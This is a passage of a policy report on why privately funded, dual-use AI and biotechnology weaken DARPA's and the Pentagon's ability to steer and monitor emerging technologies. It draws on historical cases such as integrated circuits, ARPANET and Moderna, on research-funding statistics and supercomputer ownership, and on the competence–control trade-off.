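# Why dual-use, privately developed AI and biotechnology weaken government agencies' ability to shape and monitor emerging technologies

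## What DARPA does and how it steered earlier technologies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. The department created it in 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, and it has since helped fund stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and the research that led to the internet. For much of that time, the government tended to learn of new military technologies early because it was paying for the work. But companies now do much of the leading research in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, often with money from investors and customers.

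In May 2023 DARPA issued a request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI*, seeking outside advice on these issues in fields from autonomous systems and AI assurance to biotechnology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy, replied on 9 June, the deadline, and began with the more basic question of how much influence DARPA still had.

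*How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (Institute for Progress, 2023) argues that AI and bioengineering have extremely broad applications, which create commercial opportunity. Much state-of-the-art research therefore happens inside private companies, out of view of universities and government funders. In the paper's view, this makes it harder for an agency such as DARPA to shape the course of a technology and to learn of developments that matter for national security, and cheap copying further weakens the agency's influence. The paper doesn't quantify either effect or name the "many" twentieth-century technologies with which it contrasts AI and bioengineering.

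In this report, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Shaping a technology means changing what developers build, how fast they build it, or what safeguards they include. An alert channel is any route by which an agency learns of a new capability or an incident early enough to act. Leverage is how much an agency can change a developer's choices by giving or withholding money, orders, permission or information. It depends on what else the developer has. A $25 million grant can decide the future of a start-up with no other backer but make little difference to a company with billions of its own. An agency can have an alert channel without the ability to shape a technology, or the reverse. It may know well in advance what a company is building and have no means of changing it, or it may have strong rules and still miss an accident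 in a single laboratory.

### How DARPA works

DARPA runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency had more than 200 government employees, including 100 programme managers who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year and spent it mainly through contracts with outside organisations. In the 2020 fiscal year, companies carried out 62 per cent of the research by value ($2.3 billion) and universities 18 per cent. Federal laboratories, nonprofits and a few foreign bodies did most of the rest.

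A DARPA programme manager generally stays three to five years, and about a quarter of the managers leave each year. Managers create their own programmes and pick the "performers", the agency's word for those who do the work. Peer review is optional, though the agency's leadership must agree to start or end a project. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, a manager usually inherits a programme and selects projects largely by a review panel's rankings. Critics say that the turnover at DARPA leads to lost institutional knowledge and duplicated effort. But it also helps the agency learn about new technology early, because DARPA hires from universities, start-ups and industry, and someone who ran a laboratory last year has a good idea of what former colleagues are trying to build. Managers learn more through workshops, conferences and travel.

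Before a programme begins, its manager sets milestones. Funding typically lasts three to five years, about as long as it takes to learn whether an idea is feasible, and continues only if the work makes progress. If the work stalls, the manager can quickly end the project and move the money elsewhere. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why such terms give the state control. The contract specifies what the company must do, and full or continued payment depends on the company doing it. Johansen and Kruck write that a state wants to prevent half-hearted effort and the development or use of a technology in ways it does not want. Staged payment helps against both, as long as the company wants the next payment.

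Funding conditions can cover safeguards as well as performance. DARPA required the managers of its neuroscience programmes to engage an independent panel on ethical, legal and social implications at the start of a project. In Insect Allies, a programme to alter the traits of growing crops using insects and plant viruses, the agency confined the final demonstrations to biosecure greenhouses and said it would not fund any open release. In 2018, a group of scientists and lawyers argued in *Science* that a simplified version of the work, using existing technology, could produce a weapon against almost any crop, regardless of what happened inside the greenhouses. DARPA answered that the aim was to protect the food supply. The dispute is a reason not to see the agency as a neutral guardian, because a funder can impose limits on a project and still have chosen a risky one.

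All these powers depend on funding. DARPA does not license products or write rules for an industry, and a company that declines its funding does not have to meet its milestones or send it progress reports. To make the funding easier to accept, Congress in 1989 let the agency use "other transactions", agreements outside the normal procurement regulations, so that it could reach commercial firms unwilling or unable to work under those regulations. As another inducement, DARPA let performers in a call for work on AI in biology keep the intellectual property and data sets for commercial use, and sought only limited government rights to the technical data. Open calls remain a standard tool. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes one for AI and cyber warfare, with abstracts due in November 2026.

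DARPA also does not buy the finished systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, it funds basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but not the later stages that turn a prototype into a working system. Another organization, usually one of the military services, has to take the technology further. The services are not always willing to do so. The Air Force, for example, at first resisted investing in stealth.

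### From government money to a civilian market

The older way of steering a technology relied on government purchases as much as on development funding. An agency paid for development and specified what the device had to do. That agency or another part of government then bought the first units at prices few private customers would have paid. At this stage, the government could influence the design and knew early what was being developed. Makers then learned to produce more cheaply, and civilian buyers followed. As the civilian market grew, makers gained other customers and the government's leverage tended to fall.

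Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor, followed this course closely, although the decisive buyers were NASA and the Air Force rather than DARPA. Mass production began with two government decisions, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a RAND paper on the microelectronics industry. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them to guide the Minuteman II missile. Private buyers had doubts, and IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers.

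| Year | Integrated circuits shipped ($ million) | Shipped to federal government ($ million) | Federal share of integrated circuits | Federal share of all semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 35% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 25% |

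The federal figures come from Slomovic and include devices for the Defense Department, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the aviation authorities. The integrated circuit figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. The online History of Computer Communications reproduces the same series and credits Apollo and Minuteman with driving the market through 1964.

These orders were effective for several reasons. High prices for the first units justified the makers' investment, and progress payments gave them cash while they worked. Large volumes lowered costs, which fall steeply in this industry as a maker gains experience. The military gave makers detailed reports on how the devices performed, and it demanded reliability under heat and radiation that no civilian customer needed. It also wanted a second supplier for each device, which spread know-how from one company to another. Early transistors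 used germanium, but the services wanted devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures, which was a major source of demand for silicon.

Federal purchases of integrated circuits grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but the federal share of the market fell by nearly two thirds because civilian demand grew much faster. For semiconductors of all kinds, the federal share peaked at 48 per cent in 1960, was down to 6 per cent in 1973, and was 12 per cent in 1977, the last year in Slomovic's series.

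ARPANET, the computer network that DARPA (then called ARPA) built from the late 1960s, had no commercial market at first. The agency already paid for computing research at the universities it wanted to link. It specified the small computers that would pass packets of data between sites and hired Bolt Beranek and Newman, a private engineering firm in Massachusetts, to build them. The first four sites, three universities and the Stanford Research Institute, were connected by the end of 1969. According to a much-repeated story, the agency committed $1 million to the first cross-country network after a 15-minute conversation, which a press article on the blog Law in Action dates to 1965. Both the sum and the date are anecdotal, but the story is consistent with how the agency worked, since one official could start a programme.

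In January 1983, the Defense Department made TCP/IP the required standard for computers on ARPANET. The internet still runs on this set of communication rules. Commercial internet service became widespread only in the 1990s, more than twenty years after ARPANET's first links. In the meantime, the government paid for the network, decided who could join and set the rules, so it hardly needed a separate way to monitor what was happening there.

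DARPA's grant to Moderna, by contrast, went to a company with private backers and plans of its own. Moderna was a young firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developing drugs made of messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. DARPA gave it a "seedling" grant of $0.7 million in March 2013, and in October awarded up to $24.6 million more for as long as five years (Moderna, 2013). Through the programme behind the grant, ADEPT: PROTECT, DARPA sought near-immediate protection against new infections and engineered biological weapons, including unknown ones. It wanted mRNA that would prompt a patient's own body to make protective antibodies.

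In its announcement, Moderna named rare diseases and oncology as its first commercial aims, and its chief executive called the DARPA work a "new therapeutic area" for the company. Vaccines had not been a high priority for Derrick Rossi, the stem cell biologist whose research led to the firm, according to *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines*. By 2018, Moderna listed infectious diseases first among its fields of work. The grant probably contributed to that change, but it is hard to say how much, because by then the company also had partnerships with the drug makers AstraZeneca and Merck, and it might have turned to infectious diseases without DARPA.

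The payments followed the staged pattern. *ADEPT : PROTECT*, DARPA's summary of the program, says that the agency first used basic research money to show that genetic instructions for antibodies could protect animals against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. DARPA then used applied research money to pay Moderna to begin tests in primates and manufacture the product to clinical standards. Moderna itself paid for the first human trial, in 22 healthy volunteers, and reported the results in 2019. DARPA in one place calls this a trial of an RNA vaccine, but the product carried instructions for an antibody.

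DARPA can take some credit for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, but less than if it had paid for the vaccine. It had been investing in vaccines made of DNA or RNA since 2011, according to DARPA's *Adept/P3*, or since 2012, according to the summary. The 2013 grant paid for antibody drugs, but it also helped to develop the platform and show that the platform was safe in people. In October 2020 Moderna announced a further DARPA award of up to $56 million for a mobile unit that could make vaccines and treatments quickly. Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation that December.

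### Private contractors in the Cold War

Texas Instruments, Bolt Beranek and Newman, and most of the other firms that built American military technology were private companies. Since companies also did this work in the 1960s, the fact that they do it now cannot by itself explain a loss of government influence. The usual reply is that the state was the earlier contractors' main source of funds and main customer. That reply is sound in principle, because leverage depends on who pays and who buys, but it holds very unevenly across the three cases.

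ARPANET is the clearest example. Private companies built the network, but no other customer was ready to order one, so DARPA could set the terms.

The reply is right about semiconductor sales but mostly wrong about their invention. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 with its own money, for use in telephone exchanges. Its managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they told the military about it only one week before the public announcement. Slomovic points out that they could do this because the work had no government funding. So a decade before DARPA existed, the armed forces were late to learn of a very important dual-use technology from a private laboratory that had a commercial motive for keeping quiet.

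The armed services also failed to pick the winning design for the integrated circuit when they funded research into miniaturisation. The Army Signal Corps spent $26 million on one approach between 1957 and 1963, mainly at the electronics company RCA, while the Navy tried a second and the Air Force a third. In 1958, without government funding, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working circuit that fitted none of these programmes. He knew the military was interested, and his company apparently had military buyers in mind. The Air Force then awarded Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea. According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that Slomovic quotes, almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. The state acted as a customer willing to pay for whichever design worked, but it held that position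 for only a few years, and by 1967 most integrated circuits went to other buyers.

Commercial chip makers grew less willing to serve the military, which wanted unusual specifications, long testing and decades of identical spare parts, in quantities that were hard to predict. In 1979 the Defense Department began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. Slomovic reports that the main reason given was the military's loss of technological leadership and leverage. The programme began at about $200 million and was approaching $1 billion by 1988.

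With that money, all six contractors in the first phase delivered working systems, and Slomovic thought the programme was probably giving the United States several years' lead over the Soviet Union in weapons electronics. But it did not restore the department's old relationship with industry. Intel refused to take part, and both Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited the risk of severe security restrictions. Participating firms put in about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell the results commercially, while the department wanted to restrict commercial use and spread the technology among defence suppliers. IBM combined the new chips with its proprietary technology, which the department could not force it to share. By 1988, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips.

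Johansen and Kruck developed their theory to explain American policy on autonomous weapons. They argue mainly that a state cannot have both the most capable private experts and the fullest control over them, because tight rules deprive it of some expertise. Where a technology has commercial uses, firms have their own reasons to innovate, and the faster the field moves, the less the state has to offer them. The chip programme fits this account, but Slomovic suggests that the government had also become less willing to take technical risks, for fear of overspending and bad publicity, and programme managers hesitated to put untried chips into their weapons. The military's own caution may therefore explain some of the influence it lost to the civilian market.

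The military had already lost its hold over chip makers by the 1970s because chips had broad commercial use. This history weakens the Institute for Progress's claim that such use first became a problem for defence agencies with AI and bioengineering. It still supports the claim that commercial use reduces agencies' influence, since the military's leverage fell as the civilian market grew and did not return when the government offered more money.

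Moderna's history reverses the older order of events. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, the company had no product on the market until its COVID-19 vaccine, and investors and partners paid for its research for about ten years. A 2018 financing round raised $500 million, about twenty times DARPA's entire 2013 commitment to the company. DARPA did not depend on Moderna alone. Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs* (2013) noted that two other companies working on RNA drugs, Sarepta and Tekmira, had large-scale support from the US military.

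Public money did matter to mRNA as a whole. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) found $337 million in government grants and contracts from before the pandemic that were directly related to the vaccines. The Defense Department provided $72 million, the National Institutes of Health $116 million, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a federal health agency, $148 million. Lalani called the total conservative, according to Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement*. The study also counted $5.9 billion that had contributed indirectly.

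The United States spent $29.2 billion on mRNA vaccines after the pandemic began, more than eighty times the direct investment that the study found from the previous decades. NASA and the Air Force had ordered integrated circuits before there was an established market for them, so they could influence how the industry grew. With mRNA, the government became the dominant customer only after private investors had built the companies. DARPA's $25 million could interest Moderna in antibodies against infectious disease, but Moderna could have continued its mRNA work without the money.

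## Who now pays for AI and biotechnology research

Moderna's reliance on private money fits a broader shift toward private funding in American research over the past sixty years. Most of that shift happened before large language models were on the market, so AI cannot be the main cause.

### Sixty years of American research funding

The US federal government paid for 67 per cent of the country's research and development (R&D) in 1964 and 18 per cent in 2022, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The business share rose from 31 to 75 per cent over the same period, passing the federal share in 1980. Universities, nonprofits and state governments paid for the rest.

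These totals combine basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind; applied research, which has a practical goal; and experimental development, which turns the results into new or better products. Development takes about two thirds of the money. The federal government still funds a larger share of basic and applied research than of development. NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* counts the two kinds of research together.

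| Year | Federal share of all R&D | Business share of all R&D | Federal share of basic and applied research | Business share of basic and applied research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 67% | 31% | 63% | 31% |
| 1990 | 40% | 55% | 48% | 41% |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% | 40% | 46% |
| 2010 | 31% | 61% | 45% | 38% |
| 2022 | 18% | 75% | 34% | 50% |

The federal share of all R&D had already fallen 42 percentage points by 2000. It then recovered somewhat, because federal spending grew by about half after inflation between 2000 and 2010 while business spending grew slowly. A government can therefore regain some of its lost share by spending more.

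In 2017 dollars, federal research spending rose from $78 billion in 1964 to $139 billion in 2022, according to NCSES's *Federal Funding for Research Increased from 2010 to 2022*. It fell by a fifth between 1967 and 1975, which explains part of the early decline in the federal share. But business spending, estimated from the shares, grew nearly sixteenfold over the whole period, from about $36 billion to about $570 billion. Federal spending also grew more slowly than the economy, falling from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 per cent in 2022. If it had kept pace with the economy and business spending had been the same, the federal share in 2022 would have been about 40 per cent, more than twice the actual share but still well short of a majority.

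The newest edition, NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), estimates a further rise to $993 billion in 2024. According to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), the federal government paid $173.4 billion in 2023 and an estimated $185.9 billion in 2024, while businesses paid $703.9 billion and an estimated $743.0 billion. The federal share was therefore 18.5 per cent in 2023 and an estimated 18.7 per cent in 2024, and the business share was about 75 per cent in both years. The decline in the federal share may have paused, but NCSES warns that 2023 and 2024 are hard to compare with earlier years because some companies stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the definition of R&D.

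For basic research alone, the federal share was 40 per cent in 2024. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, puts the amount at $58.8 billion and notes that the government is still the largest funder. But its lead over business has narrowed since 2000, when the federal share was 58 per cent and the business share 19 per cent. By 2024 businesses were paying for 34 per cent.

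The departments also fund different types of organisation. In the 2024 fiscal year the Defense Department committed $56.1 billion to R&D at companies, 80 per cent of all federal R&D money for businesses. The Department of Health and Human Services committed $27.1 billion to universities and only $4.1 billion to companies. The growth of private funding therefore affects defence agencies more directly, because the companies they are trying to influence can now draw on $743 billion of business money, while university laboratories have fewer alternatives to federal grants.

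### AI: models, computers, people and capital

National statistics report R&D spending on software but do not report AI separately. Software products and embedded software accounted for 42 per cent of business R&D in 2023, or roughly $300 billion, well above the federal government's total R&D spending. Most of that software was not AI, so the figure indicates only the scale of the industry in which AI developers work.

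Counts of models give a more direct measure. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models from 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from a university alone. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled the list by selecting models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited. The list could therefore omit a smaller academic model that is important to a defence agency. However, industry's lead in the most capable general models is too large for the selection method to explain.

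An agency cannot easily make up for its lack of involvement by reading what the companies publish. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their most expensive models.

Ownership of the computers has changed just as much, and more recently. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large computing clusters suited to AI, dating from 2019 to March 2025. Companies' share of the computing performance in the data set rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The US Energy Department had the largest machine in the world as recently as June 2023.

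| Date | Largest AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Power | Estimated hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Energy Department | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US Energy Department | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

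Governments kept building supercomputers, but the performance of their leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company machines. By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The data set covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so a single large addition could shift the public and private shares. Pilz and colleagues still consider the change in ownership robust. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the missing machines are probably mostly private and the true private share may be higher than 80 per cent. A government agency or a professor can also get computing power without owning a supercomputer by renting it from a cloud company, although renting more than a few thousand chips costs more than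 most academic groups can afford.

The evidence on where researchers work is thinner, and some of it suggests a shift towards academia. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The summary calls this a notable reversal but gives no numbers for either destination, so it is unclear whether most graduates chose universities or only most of the increase did. If the change lasts, it would help an agency like DARPA, which recruits from universities and funds research there. However, more researchers would not give universities the computers needed to train a leading model.

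Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. This affects both companies and public agencies, and may intensify competition for the people already in the country.

The largest sums are in the capital budgets of four companies. At the end of October 2026, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX*, an independent blog post (Fitzgerald, 2026), puts the total at $720–740 billion, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Third-quarter spending was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. Much of the money goes on data centres and their chips.

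### Biotechnology: public science and private products

In the 2024 fiscal year, the Department of Health and Human Services committed $48.8 billion to R&D, most of it through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. DARPA's entire budget, across all fields, is less than a tenth of that amount. Drug makers in the United States spend very roughly $100 billion a year on research. On these figures, the public share of health research is around a third, far higher than in frontier AI, but it varies widely by type of work.

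Basic biology is still mainly a public enterprise. Universities spent $66.8 billion on life-science R&D in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*. The health department's funding for universities, $27.1 billion, equals about 40 per cent of that. Other federal agencies, states, charities and the universities themselves pay for most of the rest.

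Companies rely heavily on the results. Between 2013 and 2024, articles in the biological and biomedical sciences received 27 per cent of citations to scientific articles in US patents, more than any other field, and the health sciences came second with 25 per cent. A public funder of this work therefore has some influence over what companies can later make, although it may not know which company will use a discovery or for what.

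Private companies do most drug development. They pay for most of the testing in people, the most expensive stage, and choose diseases for which they expect sales of a treatment to cover the cost. The government can become the main customer in an emergency, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines, but in ordinary years it has to interest companies that already have profitable work.

Making DNA to order is also a commercial business. A laboratory sends a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. National research statistics do not list this trade separately, so they do not show what share of it is publicly funded. Customers include university laboratories that pay with federal grants, so the government is indirectly one of the industry's larger buyers, even though it does not fund the suppliers' own research.

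AI models for biology have more mixed origins. Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but trained it on a public archive of protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining, often with government money. University groups and nonprofit institutes have also built leading models of proteins and DNA, partly because these have so far needed much less computing power than the largest language models. A public agency can still pay for a competitive project in this field, and it has a say over much of the useful data because it funds the experiments that produce it.

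The government could reduce its share of biology research funding by cutting its own spending. According to NCSES, the administration asked Congress to cut federal health R&D from $46.6 billion in 2025 to $30.0 billion in 2026, a fall of more than a third. If Congress had agreed and drug makers had spent the same as before, the public share would have fallen from about a third to less than a quarter.

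### What share of the money an agency controls

If G is public spending in a field and P is private spending, the public share is G/(G+P), which equals 1/(1+P/G). The share therefore depends only on the ratio of private to public spending. An agency keeps its share only if its budget grows as fast as private spending.

For DARPA, G is about $4 billion. HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending, lists $1.73 billion for *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, $0.36 billion for *Emerging Opportunities* and $0.35 billion for *Advanced Enabling Technologies* in the request for the 2026 fiscal year. These three budget lines alone add up to $2.44 billion. The contract figures for 2020 imply an agency total of about $3.7 billion, so $4 billion is a reasonable round number. For P, the middle of the range for the four companies is $730 billion.

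| Case | G | P | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, three budget lines only | $2.44 billion | $730 billion | 0.3% |
| DARPA, whole budget (rounded) | $4 billion | $730 billion | 0.5% |
| DARPA with ten times its budget | $40 billion | $730 billion | 5% |
| All Defense Department R&D, 2024 | $98 billion | $730 billion | 12% |
| A neglected niche (invented figures) | $25 million | $5 million | 83% |

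The niche could be a treatment for an infection that soldiers might encounter abroad but few paying patients ever catch. DARPA could multiply the funding in such a field by six with $25 million. The same amount would raise the four companies' capital spending by about 0.003 per cent.

The calculation for AI overstates both the companies' and DARPA's spending on AI research. The companies' capital spending pays for buildings and equipment of every kind, including Amazon's warehouses, and many of the data centres will run products for customers rather than train new models. DARPA spends much of its budget on things other than AI. If only 5 per cent of the companies' spending, or $36.5 billion, supports AI research, DARPA's whole budget would be 10 per cent of the combined total. If DARPA also spent only a quarter of its budget on AI, its share would be just under 3 per cent. The exact figure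 is very uncertain, but no plausible correction gives DARPA a large share.

Private spending could also fall if investors lose patience. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in one day after reporting its results. But private spending would have to drop by about 95 per cent, to $36 billion, before DARPA's $4 billion made up a tenth of the total.

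The Pentagon's research budget may shrink. Its request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.1 billion for basic research and $6.1 billion for applied research, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The combined amount is 13 per cent, or about $1.3 billion, less than in 2026. For DARPA and other defence-wide agencies, the request would slightly increase funding for basic research and cut funding for applied research by $319 million.

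An agency's share of research spending is best read as a measure of how easily developers could carry on without its money, which is only one source of leverage. Heavy spending does not guarantee influence, as the Army Signal Corps found when it picked the wrong design for miniature electronics. An agency with a tiny share can sometimes have a great deal of influence if it pays for a safety test that no company wants to fund, or for the first demonstration of an idea that investors think is hopeless. A government can also influence developers by passing laws, even if it funds none of their research.

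### Whether dual use causes the shift

The Institute for Progress attributes the shift toward private funding to the broad commercial uses of AI and bioengineering. Dual use alone does not explain it, because aircraft and nuclear reactors also had both military and civilian uses, and both industries were growing in 1964, when the federal share of American R&D peaked.

Private funding has followed customer demand more closely than breadth of use. ARPANET had about as many potential uses as any technology of its time, yet it stayed in government hands for lack of other customers. Modern obesity drugs have few uses by comparison, but private companies fund their development because millions of patients want them.

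In both examples, the outcome depends on the size of civilian demand. Integrated circuits fit the same pattern, because the government's share of purchases fell as civilian customers multiplied, even though the circuits' potential uses hardly changed.

AI computing offers a recent test within a single technology. In 2019 the largest clusters mostly served government science. Companies then trained models with commercial uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which attracted investment. That investment paid for larger clusters and more capable models, which attracted more users. Pilz and colleagues see this cycle as the main reason ownership shifted toward companies. This supports the view that demand drove the shift, but it does not completely rule out breadth of use as a cause. The models also became useful for many more tasks during those years, which probably helped create the demand.

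Civilian demand weakens a government's position mainly where developers can get what they need from sources other than the government. Until 1954 US law did not let private companies own nuclear reactors, and for another ten years the government kept ownership of the fuel, so utilities that wanted nuclear electricity needed the government's permission and material. AI developers can get chips, data and staff on the open market, and no federal agency owns an equivalent of the fuel.

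The funding of AI in China also suggests that the technology alone does not determine who pays for it. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Quartz, but Chinese state funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI companies since 2000. The public share of China's AI funding cannot be calculated from these figures, because the private figure is a flow and the state figure is a total over more than two decades. But they show that a government can choose to remain a major investor in a technology with enormous commercial uses.

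A comparison with aviation suggests that governments have less influence over a product that also has many civilian uses. Airlines are a huge market, but they do not buy fighter aircraft, so an air force can still set the terms for a new fighter. A general AI model, by contrast, can both write software for a bank and analyse reports for an intelligence agency. Because civilian customers pay for the same product that the military wants, a developer can refuse the military's terms without giving up the product.

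The argument that private funding weakens government influence is strong for frontier AI models. Companies fund these models mainly because civilian demand is large, and dual use means that the technology this demand pays for can also serve military purposes. The argument is much weaker for AI that only armed forces would buy, such as software to guide a particular weapon, because the government is still the main customer and can specify what it wants.

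The claim holds for some parts of biotechnology but not others. Drug makers and DNA suppliers can largely manage without DARPA, but much of basic biology would stop without federal grants. Defences against rare or engineered diseases have few private buyers until an outbreak begins, so a small agency can still be the largest funder of that work, even though biotechnology as a whole has a vast commercial market.

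## What the Pentagon can still demand of AI companies

The Pentagon funds only a small share of AI development, but it can still set terms in its contracts, threaten to compel supply, or exclude a company from defence work. Other parts of the government can restrict exports or pay for public data centres. With most of these measures, the government can lose some of the expertise it wanted from a company by pressing it harder.

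### The competence–control trade-off

Johansen and Kruck describe a competence–control trade-off. A highly capable firm is useful to a state because it knows things that officials do not, but the same knowledge makes it hard to supervise. A less capable firm would be easier to control but would produce worse technology.

A state can respond in four ways. Under hard regulation, it leaves the work to private firms but sets binding rules, monitors the firms and punishes violations. Under soft regulation, it encourages voluntary codes and uses few, flexible contract terms. In centralised capacity-building, it develops its own staff and equipment so that it could manage without the firms. In collaborative capacity-building, it pools resources with the firms, which cooperate because they want the arrangement to continue.

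Johansen and Kruck expect the choice to depend on rapid technological change, which makes private expertise more valuable to the state, and rivalry with another power, which makes control more valuable. They tested this on US policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Predicted approach | Matching period in US policy |
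|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Early 2020s |

In their account, each approach disappointed officials and so led to the next. From 1983, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative funded joint work with universities and firms, but it ended in 1993 without producing the general AI it had aimed for. In the 2000s the Army gave Boeing a partner-like role in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Defence leaders found the programme hard to oversee, and the Army eventually cancelled it. The Pentagon then put more research money into its own agencies and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but companies were better at attracting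 skilled staff. By the early 2020s the government was again spending more on AI contractors, while also vetting drones more strictly and banning the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

The sequence fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. Each of the four combinations occurs in only one period, so each prediction rests on a single case, and much depends on how Johansen and Kruck classify each period. They treat technological change as moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off. Yet Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. The evidence against party politics as an explanation for the changes is stronger, because soft regulation continued from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's first term, and centralised capacity-building continued from Obama's second term into Donald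 Trump's first.

Johansen and Kruck chose the United States as a typical case and accept that this limits how far their findings apply. They expect similar patterns in India, Israel and the United Kingdom, and they leave biotechnology to future research. Autonomous weapons are also easier for a defence ministry to control than general AI models, because armed forces are their main buyers.

### Public computers, shares and export licences

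A government with enough computing power of its own could rely less on companies, which is the aim of centralised capacity-building. The administration's defence request for 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. That is about 6 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026, but more than six times the estimated hardware cost of Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of early 2025.

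Even with publicly owned computers, the Pentagon would still need AI models to run on them. If it could not recruit people able to train a leading model, it would have to use companies' models under their licence terms, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Publicly owned computers would protect the Pentagon if a cloud company cut off service, but they would give it little say over what AI developers build next.

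Congress may not provide the money. The administration asked for it in a separate $350 billion package through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the requested spending into the ordinary defence bill. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a news item beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

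The Pentagon can also buy shares. Shareholders can usually vote, and a large one may negotiate a board seat or access to private information. In a small supplier, this could give the Pentagon real influence over what the company makes. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel wanted safeguards on such investments, an oversight board and briefings.

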